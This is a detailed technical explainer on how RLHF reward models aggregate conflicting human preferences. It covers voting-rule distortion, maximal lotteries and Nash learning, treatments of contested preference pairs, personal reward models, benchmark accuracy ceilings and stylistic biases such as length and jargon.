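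The colour cycle illustrates this trade-off. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer red to blue, two-thirds prefer blue to green, and two-thirds prefer green to red. If the embedding is the same for red and green, they must have equal scores, and the reward model can't represent the preference for green over red. If the embedding distinguishes all three colours, there is still no set of scores that fits the cycle. In both cases, the best prediction is 50% for every pair, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison.

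Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and MT-Bench. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

That last finding calls for caution, because adding detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The part of the reward model that computes the score can ignore the new information, so if the total rose, something else must be the cause, such as imperfect fitting. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that a larger reward model will resolve conflicts among annotators, but a weak reason to prefer a less detailed embedding. An agreement cost can also exist without a cycle. The five people's colour rankings have an agreement cost because no scores fit them exactly, although their majority verdicts are consistent.

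### What choices leave out

Because choices don't show how strongly people feel, a voting rule can pick a response that gives them less benefit on average than another would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss:

distortion = highest achievable average value / average value of what the method picks

A distortion of 1 means that people get all the value they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half of it. A method's distortion is its worst case over all possible populations.

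The researchers assume that each person gives each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values. The higher the number k, the more likely people are to pick the response they value more. If a person values one response at 1 and the other at 0, they pick the first 73% of the time when k is 1 and 99% of the time when k is 5.

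Suppose k is 5, and one person in five values response A at 1 and all other responses at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A, while the second chooses against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. As a result, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. The pooled data look as if nobody had a preference, even though the average value of A is 0.2 and that of each other response is 0.08.

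If each person supplies only one comparison, no voting rule can detect the difference, even with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that some distortion is unavoidable. For the Borda count, and so for pooled fitting when no penalty ties the policy to the reference model, they prove an upper limit:

distortion ≤ ( (k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)) )²

The formula gives about 1.17 when the sharpness k is 1 and 6.42 when k is 5. People could therefore lose up to about 15% of the achievable value when k is 1 and up to about 84% when k is 5. These figures are upper bounds, so the true worst case may be milder, and typical losses may be much smaller.

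The penalty for leaving the reference model can make matters worse. Suppose k is 5 and 97% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost all comparisons involving A or B are against C. Both usually lose to C, but B wins slightly more often (3.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% for A) because its few supporters nearly always choose it. B therefore gets a higher score than A.

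This would do no harm if the policy could write C, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the penalty restricts the policy mainly to A and B, and the policy favours B, whose average value is 0.03, less than a sixth of A's. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k. Their proof relies on a large mismatch between the responses annotators compared and those the reference model tends to write. They leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match.

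These results also apply to Arena's leaderboard, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The top-ranked model may not be the one that gives users the most value on average. The distortion has no upper limit if the pairs of models aren't independent draws, and Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

All of this assumes that values are comparable across people, so that 0.2 means the same to everyone. No choice data can establish that. Strength ratings, such as those in HelpSteer2-Preference, record some of the intensity of preference that choices leave out, but comparing them across people requires the same assumption.

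### Replacing the score with a lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each response a probability instead of ranking the responses. The probabilities are chosen so that, if you draw one response using them and another using any other set of probabilities, on average at least as many people will prefer the first as prefer the second.

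If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the five-person example, the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is on the list. In the three-person cycle, each colour gets a probability of one-third.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a preference model that compares two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. They then train a policy to write responses that win these comparisons against the strongest possible opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery, and report that in controlled experiments the method followed majority preferences and handled cycles better than standard RLHF.

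Nash learning also has lower distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is the square root of the Borda limit, or about 1.08 when k is 1 and 2.53 when k is 5. No method can guarantee less when each voter supplies one comparison. The same worst-case limit holds for Nash learning when a penalty or constraint keeps the policy near the reference model. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would favour A over B because it uses the direct comparison between them, which A wins 71% of the time.

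These benefits come with drawbacks. A preference model can't score a response in isolation, so comparing ten responses with one another takes 45 evaluations instead of ten. Training needs an opponent as well as the policy. When preferences form a cycle, the language model has to vary its answers to be fair to the group, which makes it inconsistent. With three equally likely colours, it would give different answers two-thirds of the time when asked the same question twice.

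A lottery doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a maximal lottery always picks that one, and the other 49% never get the response they want. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning spreads its probability over several responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. They argue that there usually won't be one, because Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. But their proof that winners become rare uses the same random rankings as their result on cycles, so it is weak evidence about prompts on which a real majority has a clear favourite. Serving both groups on such prompts requires a method that keeps more than one score for each response, such as a reward model that predicts a range of scores or a separate score for each person.

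## How training handles pairs on which annotators disagree

A pair is contested when annotators favour different responses. Developers can drop a contested pair, keep only the majority's choice, keep every choice, or train a model that represents the disagreement. The table applies these options to the earlier example, in which three annotators prefer a short answer and one prefers a long one.

| Treatment | What enters training | What the reward model learns | What gets lost |
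|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Nothing | How to score responses that people agree about | Evidence about divisive questions |
| Keep the majority label | One choice of the short answer | That the short answer is better | The dissent and the size of the majority |
| Keep every label | Three choices of the short answer and one of the long answer | That about 75% of people prefer the short answer | Who chose what, and why they disagreed |
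| Model the spread | The share of annotators who gave each verdict | An average score and how much opinions vary around it | Who holds which opinion |
| Model the group or person | Each choice, with information about who made it | A separate score for each group or person | Precision, because each score rests on fewer judgments |

Keeping every label has the same effect on the Bradley–Terry loss as using a soft label, which replaces the verdict with the share of annotators who gave it (here 0.75). *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because, when people systematically disagree, the observed split is a better estimate of opinion than any one person's vote.

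With only a few annotators, though, the split is a rough estimate. If 60% of people prefer one response, four random annotators will still be unanimous about 16% of the time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) studied this problem with images that many people had labelled. With only a few labels per image, training on individual labels worked better than training on the split. With all the labels, the two methods did equally well. The same may not hold for preference pairs, but most preference datasets also have few labels per pair.

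### How standard reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority labels or all the labels, and used them to score 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, which can't be less than 50%.

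On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave an average probability of 79%. The average was 66% even on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on all the labels made the model less decisive overall, lowering these figures to 67% and 58%. But both models were about as decisive on pairs with diverging preferences as on pairs where people agreed. A policy trained with these scores would therefore learn to favor one response just as strongly when people disagree about which is better.

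A decisive score on a contested pair can be correct, because a three-to-one split can count as a diverging preference, and the right prediction is then 75% for the majority's choice. A better test is whether the gap between the scores helps to tell contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair looks more contested, on the chosen measure, than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the standard models, they treated a small score gap as the sign of disagreement, and the result was slightly worse than guessing.

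### Predicting the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues then built distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. One version treats each annotator's opinion of a response as a draw from a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the draws for two responses determines the annotator's verdict. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference. Training brings the predicted share of each verdict close to the observed share.

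This lets the model distinguish indifference from conflict. Suppose the average difference between two responses is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90% of people call the pair a tie. If it is 2, 20% do, while 23% strongly prefer the first response and another 23% strongly prefer the second. A Bradley–Terry model would give the pair a score gap of zero in both cases.

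To find contested pairs, the researchers calculated:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ × (σ_A + σ_B)

A low value suggests disagreement, because it means the averages are close together or opinions vary widely. The researchers chose the weight λ using separate data. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. The model flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

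| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little change in pairwise accuracy. But at an AUROC of 0.615, the model ranks a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. A developer who used it to remove contested pairs would also throw out many agreed ones.

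Part of the improvement may come from better labels. An earlier bell-curve method, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The comparison with standard models also depends on how researchers interpret the score gap. Nemotron, a much larger reward model, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, so its gaps tended to be larger on pairs on which annotators disagreed. Treating large gaps as the sign of disagreement would have given an AUROC of 0.600, almost as good as the newer bell-curve model's.

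Disagreement is hard to predict in other tasks too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. The resulting models ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, and their AUROC was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple method based on word counts.

### Whether filtering helps

Two experiments seem to give opposite answers about whether developers should remove contested pairs.

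In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for filtering. If 60% of people prefer response A, a single label will favour B 40% of the time, yet training gives that label the same weight as one that everyone would agree with. More labels would help, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a fairly even split to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgments per pair, depending on the confidence required.

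They instead trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF and used the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair as a substitute for annotator agreement. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a second reward model on those, and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 then compared the policy's responses with the ones annotators had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the policy's win rate and, in brackets, the share of pairs used.

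| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Filtering worked best when it kept roughly half the pairs. Lin and colleagues think stricter filtering leaves the reward model with an oversimplified representation of human preferences.

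Filtering hardly changed the reward models' pairwise accuracy. It raised their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the preferred response, but this measure can reward overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time has a calibrated accuracy of 58% if it always gives its choice a probability of 70%, and 68% if it always gives 95%, even though its choices are no better. The win rates are stronger evidence, but they reflect GPT-4's judgment, and the table shows only the best subset for each method.

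Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured agreement from actual votes on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For example, annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair, and all 22 agreed on another. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs: the pairs with the most agreement, the pairs with the least, pairs covering the range of agreement, and a random sample. Training on the set that covered the range gave the highest accuracy on new pairs, and training on the set with the least agreement gave the lowest.

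The most accurate model was not the best on every measure. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries. For relevance, the correlation was 0.74 for the model trained on pairs with a range of annotator agreement and 0.51 for the one trained on pairs with high agreement. For factual consistency, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.75 respectively. Pairs with high agreement may therefore be better for training a model to detect factual errors, and a mixture better for training it to assess relevance.

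The conflict between the two studies probably has more to do with their labels than with the amount of data, which each study kept equal across the sets it compared. Lin and colleagues used small score gaps to find pairs that people would disagree about, but Zhang and colleagues found that this method did no better than guessing, at least in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Lin and colleagues' filter may mostly have removed unreliable labels. When they had GPT-4 judge some of the pairs again, it matched the original label less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Gooding and Mansoor used only pairs with more than one vote, so a single careless annotator had less influence.

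The studies also used different tests. Gooding and Mansoor measured accuracy on a random sample of pairs, which favours training data with a similar mix of easy and hard cases. Lin and colleagues found little benefit from filtering when they used the same kind of measure. Their gains appeared when GPT-4 judged new responses, a test that Gooding and Mansoor didn't run. The studies are therefore compatible, because removing bad labels can improve a policy even though removing every pair that people find difficult can make a reward model worse at predicting their choices.

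### Agreement as a sign of strength

Developers can also keep contested pairs and use the level of agreement to set the size of the score gap. *ResponseRank* introduces a method that ranks comparisons by how strongly people seem to prefer the winner. Suppose annotators were unanimous on one pair and split three to one on another. If g₁ and g₂ are the score gaps in favour of the winners, the method maximises:

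exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

Minimizing this loss pushes both gaps above zero and makes the first larger than the second. For example, gaps of 2 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.78, while reversing them gives 1.93. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

On MultiPref, using agreement in this way raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3 percentage points over a Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response time, another possible sign of preference strength, didn't help, perhaps because it included time annotators spent answering other questions.

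The comparison model had no information about preference strength, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking method works better than ordinary soft labels. The method also treats disagreement as a weak preference, which is often wrong. Annotators have strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs, and the method shrinks the score gap for these pairs as if the annotators had no preference.

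### Separate scores for groups

A model of the spread can show that people disagree, but not which people want what. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model can't adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They instead train several reward models, alternating between estimating which group each set of preferences belongs to and refitting the groups' models. They then look for the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest average reward.

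Suppose one group values a short answer at 1 and a long one at 0, and another group has the opposite values. The best policy under this rule writes each answer half the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.5. If a medium-length answer is worth 0.6 to everyone, the policy writes that instead. Group size doesn't matter, so a group with 3% of the population has as much influence as one with 97%.

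This rule requires scores that are comparable between groups, which a Bradley–Terry model can't provide by itself because it determines only the differences between scores within a group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies using less compute, adds that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on group and personal methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, used simulated disagreements.

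Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take group size into account in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Nash learning and standard RLHF without a penalty both follow even a slight majority completely, so a tiny change in opinion can reverse the policy. Kim and colleagues instead require the probability of each response to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Ideally, the probability would equal that share.

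Their method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in every comparison, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the earlier example with five people, the lowest win rate is 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green. These upper limits add up to 100%, and so must the shares, so each share equals its limit.

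Comparisons don't always reveal the shares. If half of people rank A above B above C and half rank C above B above A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank B above A above C and half rank C above A above B, but then B instead of A is the first choice of half the population. In such cases, the method can only use the range of shares that fit the data.

Proportional responses also satisfy fewer users than always following the majority preference. When 75% of people prefer short answers, a policy that matches this split satisfies a random user 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for one that always writes short answers. To exceed 75%, the policy needs information about the person asking.

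### Personal reward models

A personal reward model scores the same response differently for different people. PAL, for example, describes each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, while SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from past interactions.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for such models. Its questions, about art, lifestyle and society, come from an existing dataset that lists what each user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators checked the resulting 2,830 pairs. The preferred responses scored at least 4.84 out of 5 on the users' criteria, and the others averaged less than 1.5.

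No model passed 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% on art, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. In this main test, Ma and colleagues gave the models no information about the user, so the results mostly measure how well a model can guess what an unknown person wants. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

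Even 76% may overstate how well the models captured individual tastes, because the preferred responses were also somewhat better in general. In the society questions, for example, annotators rated their helpfulness 4.97 on average, compared with 4.30 for the others. A simple program that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" could pick the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out shortcuts based on style, but several of the reward models did little better.

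Giving the models a user's past questions usually lowered their accuracy. Having another model first turn the history into a list of likely criteria worked better. Methods designed for personalization often did poorly, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from many.

Reward models may misjudge responses even when the prompt indicates what the user wants. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), each prompt indicates the preferred style, for example by asking for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The highest accuracy among 24 reward models was 70% at choosing between two responses and 49% at picking the right one of four. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so these figures may not hold for real users.

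A more basic objection is that personalization assumes people have stable preferences. To train some personal models, Ma and colleagues had a language model summarise users' past questions as "stable user preferences". Past questions show what interested a user, but not which answers the user would choose, or whether they would choose the same ones again. In the chatbot study described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days.

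When a person's choices vary, a personal model can fit random variation as if it were a preference. If someone has no preference about length and picks at random, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of her first five choices will go the same way, whether to the shorter answer or the longer one. A real preference may also depend on the situation. Someone might want short answers at work and long ones when studying.

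How much personalization can help depends on how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose half of a group picks the short answer 80% of the time and the other half picks the long answer 80% of the time. A general model can match only 50% of their choices, while a personal model could match 80%. If everyone picks at random, neither model can do better than 50%. Developers can tell these cases apart by testing whether a personal model predicts people's later choices better than a general one. They can't run this test on Personalized RewardBench, because it has only one question from each user.

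## How well reward models predict human choices

Researchers measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy on preference pairs held out from training. The model scores both responses in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the annotator preferred gets the higher score.

Suppose a reward model scores the responses in one pair 2.1 and 1.0, and the responses in another 7.3 and 7.2. If annotators preferred the higher-scoring response both times, both pairs count equally toward the model's accuracy, regardless of the gap between the scores. But the Bradley–Terry formula turns the first gap into a 75% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and the second into a 52% chance.

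### Checking the predicted probabilities

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make those choices. To check this, researchers can collect all the pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring response about a 75% chance of being chosen, and see whether people chose it about three-quarters of the time. If they chose it only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident. One vote per pair is enough, because the check measures the rate across the whole group. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

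A reward model can be accurate but badly calibrated. Doubling all its scores doesn't change how it ranks responses, but it turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, so a prediction of 75% becomes 90%. In training, doubling the scores moves the best possible policy as far from the reference model as halving the penalty β would.

A well-calibrated model may still fail to identify the pairs that divide people. If the model predicts 75% agreement with its choice on a group of pairs, and people agree unanimously on half of them and split evenly on the rest, they will choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time overall, but the prediction will be wrong for every pair. Detecting this requires several judgments on each pair. Zhang and colleagues used such judgments and found that the score gaps of standard reward models did not distinguish pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

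*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictions of a reward model, DRM, with individual annotators' ratings. DRM draws many possible scores for each response instead of one. On the five-point helpfulness scale in HelpSteer2, its predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the annotators' ratings. The average was 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same spread for every response. DRM's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that received both high and low ratings, but also for 38% of those on which annotators differed by at most one point.

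DRM's uncertainty still helped identify its likely mistakes. On helpfulness pairs from another benchmark, RMB, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers set aside the 30% of pairs on which it was least certain.

### What the main benchmarks measure

PPE, Frick and colleagues' benchmark, has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Arena, each with one user's vote. Frick and colleagues leave out ties when calculating accuracy.

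The correctness part uses questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Frick and colleagues had four language models write 32 responses to each question, and used the tests' own answer checks, not human votes, to find the correct ones. The reward model has to choose between a correct and an incorrect response by the same language model. The researchers assume that an expert would always prefer the correct response, but they note that correctness and human preference do not necessarily match.

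*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 cases. In most of them, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ranks the good response above each bad one 90% of the time would pass 73% of these cases if its errors were independent. The overall score is the average of six parts, which cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model rewards responses that are correct, are safe or follow instructions, not that its scores match people's tastes.

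### Current scores

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 79.8% on the human preference part of PPE and 86.5% on RewardBench 2 in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. No model in the comparison that Wang and colleagues published on 30 September 2026 scored higher on either. The table shows selected models from both papers.

| Reward model | PPE human preferences | PPE correctness | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
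| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, extended data | 79.8% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 77.3% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 64.2% | 63.2% | 76.7% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM 8B | 63.1% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| DRM-Multi 8B | 62.5% | 63.8% | 65.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1 8B | 60.2% | 60.4% | 73.9% |
| QRM-Gemma-2 27B | 52.3% | 54.8% | 76.7% |

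The benchmarks often rank models differently. Nemotron scores almost 14 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench 2 but only about one point higher on human preferences. URM scores 8 points higher than DRM on RewardBench 2 but 2 points lower on human preferences. The most extreme case is QRM, which ties with Nemotron on RewardBench 2 but scores barely above chance on human preferences. However, QRM also scores poorly on PPE's correctness questions, so it may have a problem that has little to do with human preferences in particular.

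Much of the Skywork models' performance comes from their training data. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and used human annotators, language models and earlier reward models to select 26 million. They also trained their best model on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. This raised accuracy on PPE's human preferences from 77.3% to 79.8%, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong.

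In their experiments, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score on six benchmarks by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had written guidelines, search engines and help from language models. Only one of the six benchmarks, PPE's human-preference part, consists of ordinary users' votes. Scores on the others may depend more on careful checking than on taste.

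### How close the scores are to the ceiling

PPE's human preference data has only one vote per pair, so nobody can calculate its accuracy ceiling from the dataset alone. Agreement rates from other datasets give a rough guide. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which puts the ceiling there between 63% and about 75%. For the InstructGPT annotators, the ceiling was between 72.6% and about 84%.

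In October 2024, the best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested, Athene-RM-70B, had an accuracy of 66.6% on PPE. If Arena users agree as rarely as the HH-RLHF annotators, that score could have been close to the ceiling or several points below it. If they agree as often as the InstructGPT annotators, it was at least 6 points below. The best Skywork model's newer score of 79.8% is too high for a population that agrees only 63% of the time. For a model to predict single votes that well, two random Arena users would have to agree on at least 68% of the pairs, and more if opinion is divided more evenly on some pairs than on others. That much agreement is plausible, since leaving out ties removes many of the pairs that people consider equal. If Arena users agree about as often as the InstructGPT annotators, the Skywork model is at most 4 points below the ceiling.

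A model can also exceed the ceiling if its training data contain the test answers. Frick and colleagues call such leakage "a very real possibility". Arena has published many of its votes, and Liu and colleagues collected training pairs from more than 40 public sources. If those sources included any of PPE's pairs, the 79.8% would partly reflect memorization. A new sample of Arena votes, with several people judging each pair, would measure both the model's accuracy and the ceiling.

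### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Frick and colleagues tested which benchmark measures predict whether a reward model will produce a good policy. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. For each prompt, the researchers paired a reward model's highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one chosen at random. They used these pairs to train nine policies with DPO. Over six days, Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies with one another and with three unmodified models.

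The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. That 38-point difference corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, but within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model in the test.

Accuracy on the human-preference pairs best predicted the policies' Arena scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they judged reward models by their weaker subject areas instead of their average performance. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is unreliable. The quality of the policy had almost no correlation with how well the reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots overall. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly overall while making many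 mistakes on the individual prompts from which the policy learns.

The top scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' Arena scores. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between its benchmark scores and performance on a different task, in which a language model wrote several answers to each question and the one the reward model scored highest became the final answer. The questions tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, so the correlation shows that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model finds correct answers. The Arena experiment is better evidence of what people like.

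The experiment covered only nine policies, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks better than it is. Accuracy also ranked some models in the wrong order. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, OffsetBias was less accurate than InternLM2-20B on the human pairs (59.2% against 61.0%), yet the OffsetBias policy scored 27 points higher on Arena. Arena users supplied both the test pairs and the final votes, so accuracy on their votes may be a weaker guide to what other people want.

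### Features that sway reward models

When a reward model's choice doesn't match people's, the cause is hard to find in ordinary preference pairs because the responses differ in many ways at once. A longer response may also be more complete, and one with headings may come from a better language model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs built to differ mainly in one feature: length, list-like structure, technical jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user and echoing their views), or vagueness.

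For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o write a response to each. GPT-4o then rewrote the response to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that both would carry the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. For the vagueness pairs, which were about language-processing research, the three judges were the paper's authors.

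The researchers tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, using two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs on which a model gives the version with the added feature the higher score.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which a model's choice contradicts the human majority. Despite its name, it measures disagreement and doesn't use predicted probabilities.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of the pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, as often as people did. They favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, so flattery, which the paper's title mentions, is mainly a problem for the judge models that the researchers also tested.

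The reward models favoured the five added features, while people slightly disliked them. The correlation between a feature and choices averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. A correlation of 0.36 is moderate and means that the feature accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' choices.

On average, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of the pairs. This figure is less trustworthy than the skews, because the majority verdicts were often unreliable. After removing ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators sided with the majority only 71.9% of the time for length and 74.1% for flattery. Three people flipping coins would do so 75% of the time. No model could reliably match verdicts like these, so much of the disagreement may be noise. Noise affects the skews less because random errors on single pairs partly cancel out over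 the whole set.

Miscalibration also depends on how often the version with the feature is chosen. The models contradicted people on 12.6% of the structure pairs, but a model that chose the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would contradict people who chose it equally often on only 19%. On jargon, the models contradicted people more than half the time, about as often as random choices with the same skew would have.

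### Retraining with altered responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models with more training data. They took preference pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They left the preferred response unchanged, so the new pair linked the feature with rejection. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary Arena examples.

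The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for miscalibration.

| Feature | Annotators siding with the majority | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 71.9% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | 74.1% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
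| Structure | 80.7% | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance, and the vagueness result depends on the authors' own judgments. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

The method makes models favour a feature less often, whether or not they favoured it too much before. It may therefore have moved models further from human preferences on structure, which people usually liked. To teach a model when a list is appropriate, the data would also need pairs in which the structured response is preferred.

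Newer reward models appear to be less sensitive to style, at least when one response is factually better. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on RM-Bench, whose hard cases give the worse response the more attractive style. An older Skywork model built on Gemma chose the better response in only 42.1% of these cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model chose it in 93.5%.

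### Faults in the data and faults of the model

A reward model can learn a fault from its training labels, or it can favour something the labels don't support. For example, a model that rewards broken web links after training on Anthropic's data has learned the fault from the labels, which favour responses with those links.

Pairwise accuracy can't reveal a fault that a reward model learned from its training labels if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. The test labels contain the same fault, so the model scores higher by reproducing it. The score drops only for faults that the model adds. To tell the two kinds of fault apart, researchers have to compare the model with its training labels and with new, more careful human judgments.

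Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list-like structure, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. People also preferred structured responses in the rewritten pairs, so the models had learned a preference that people do have.

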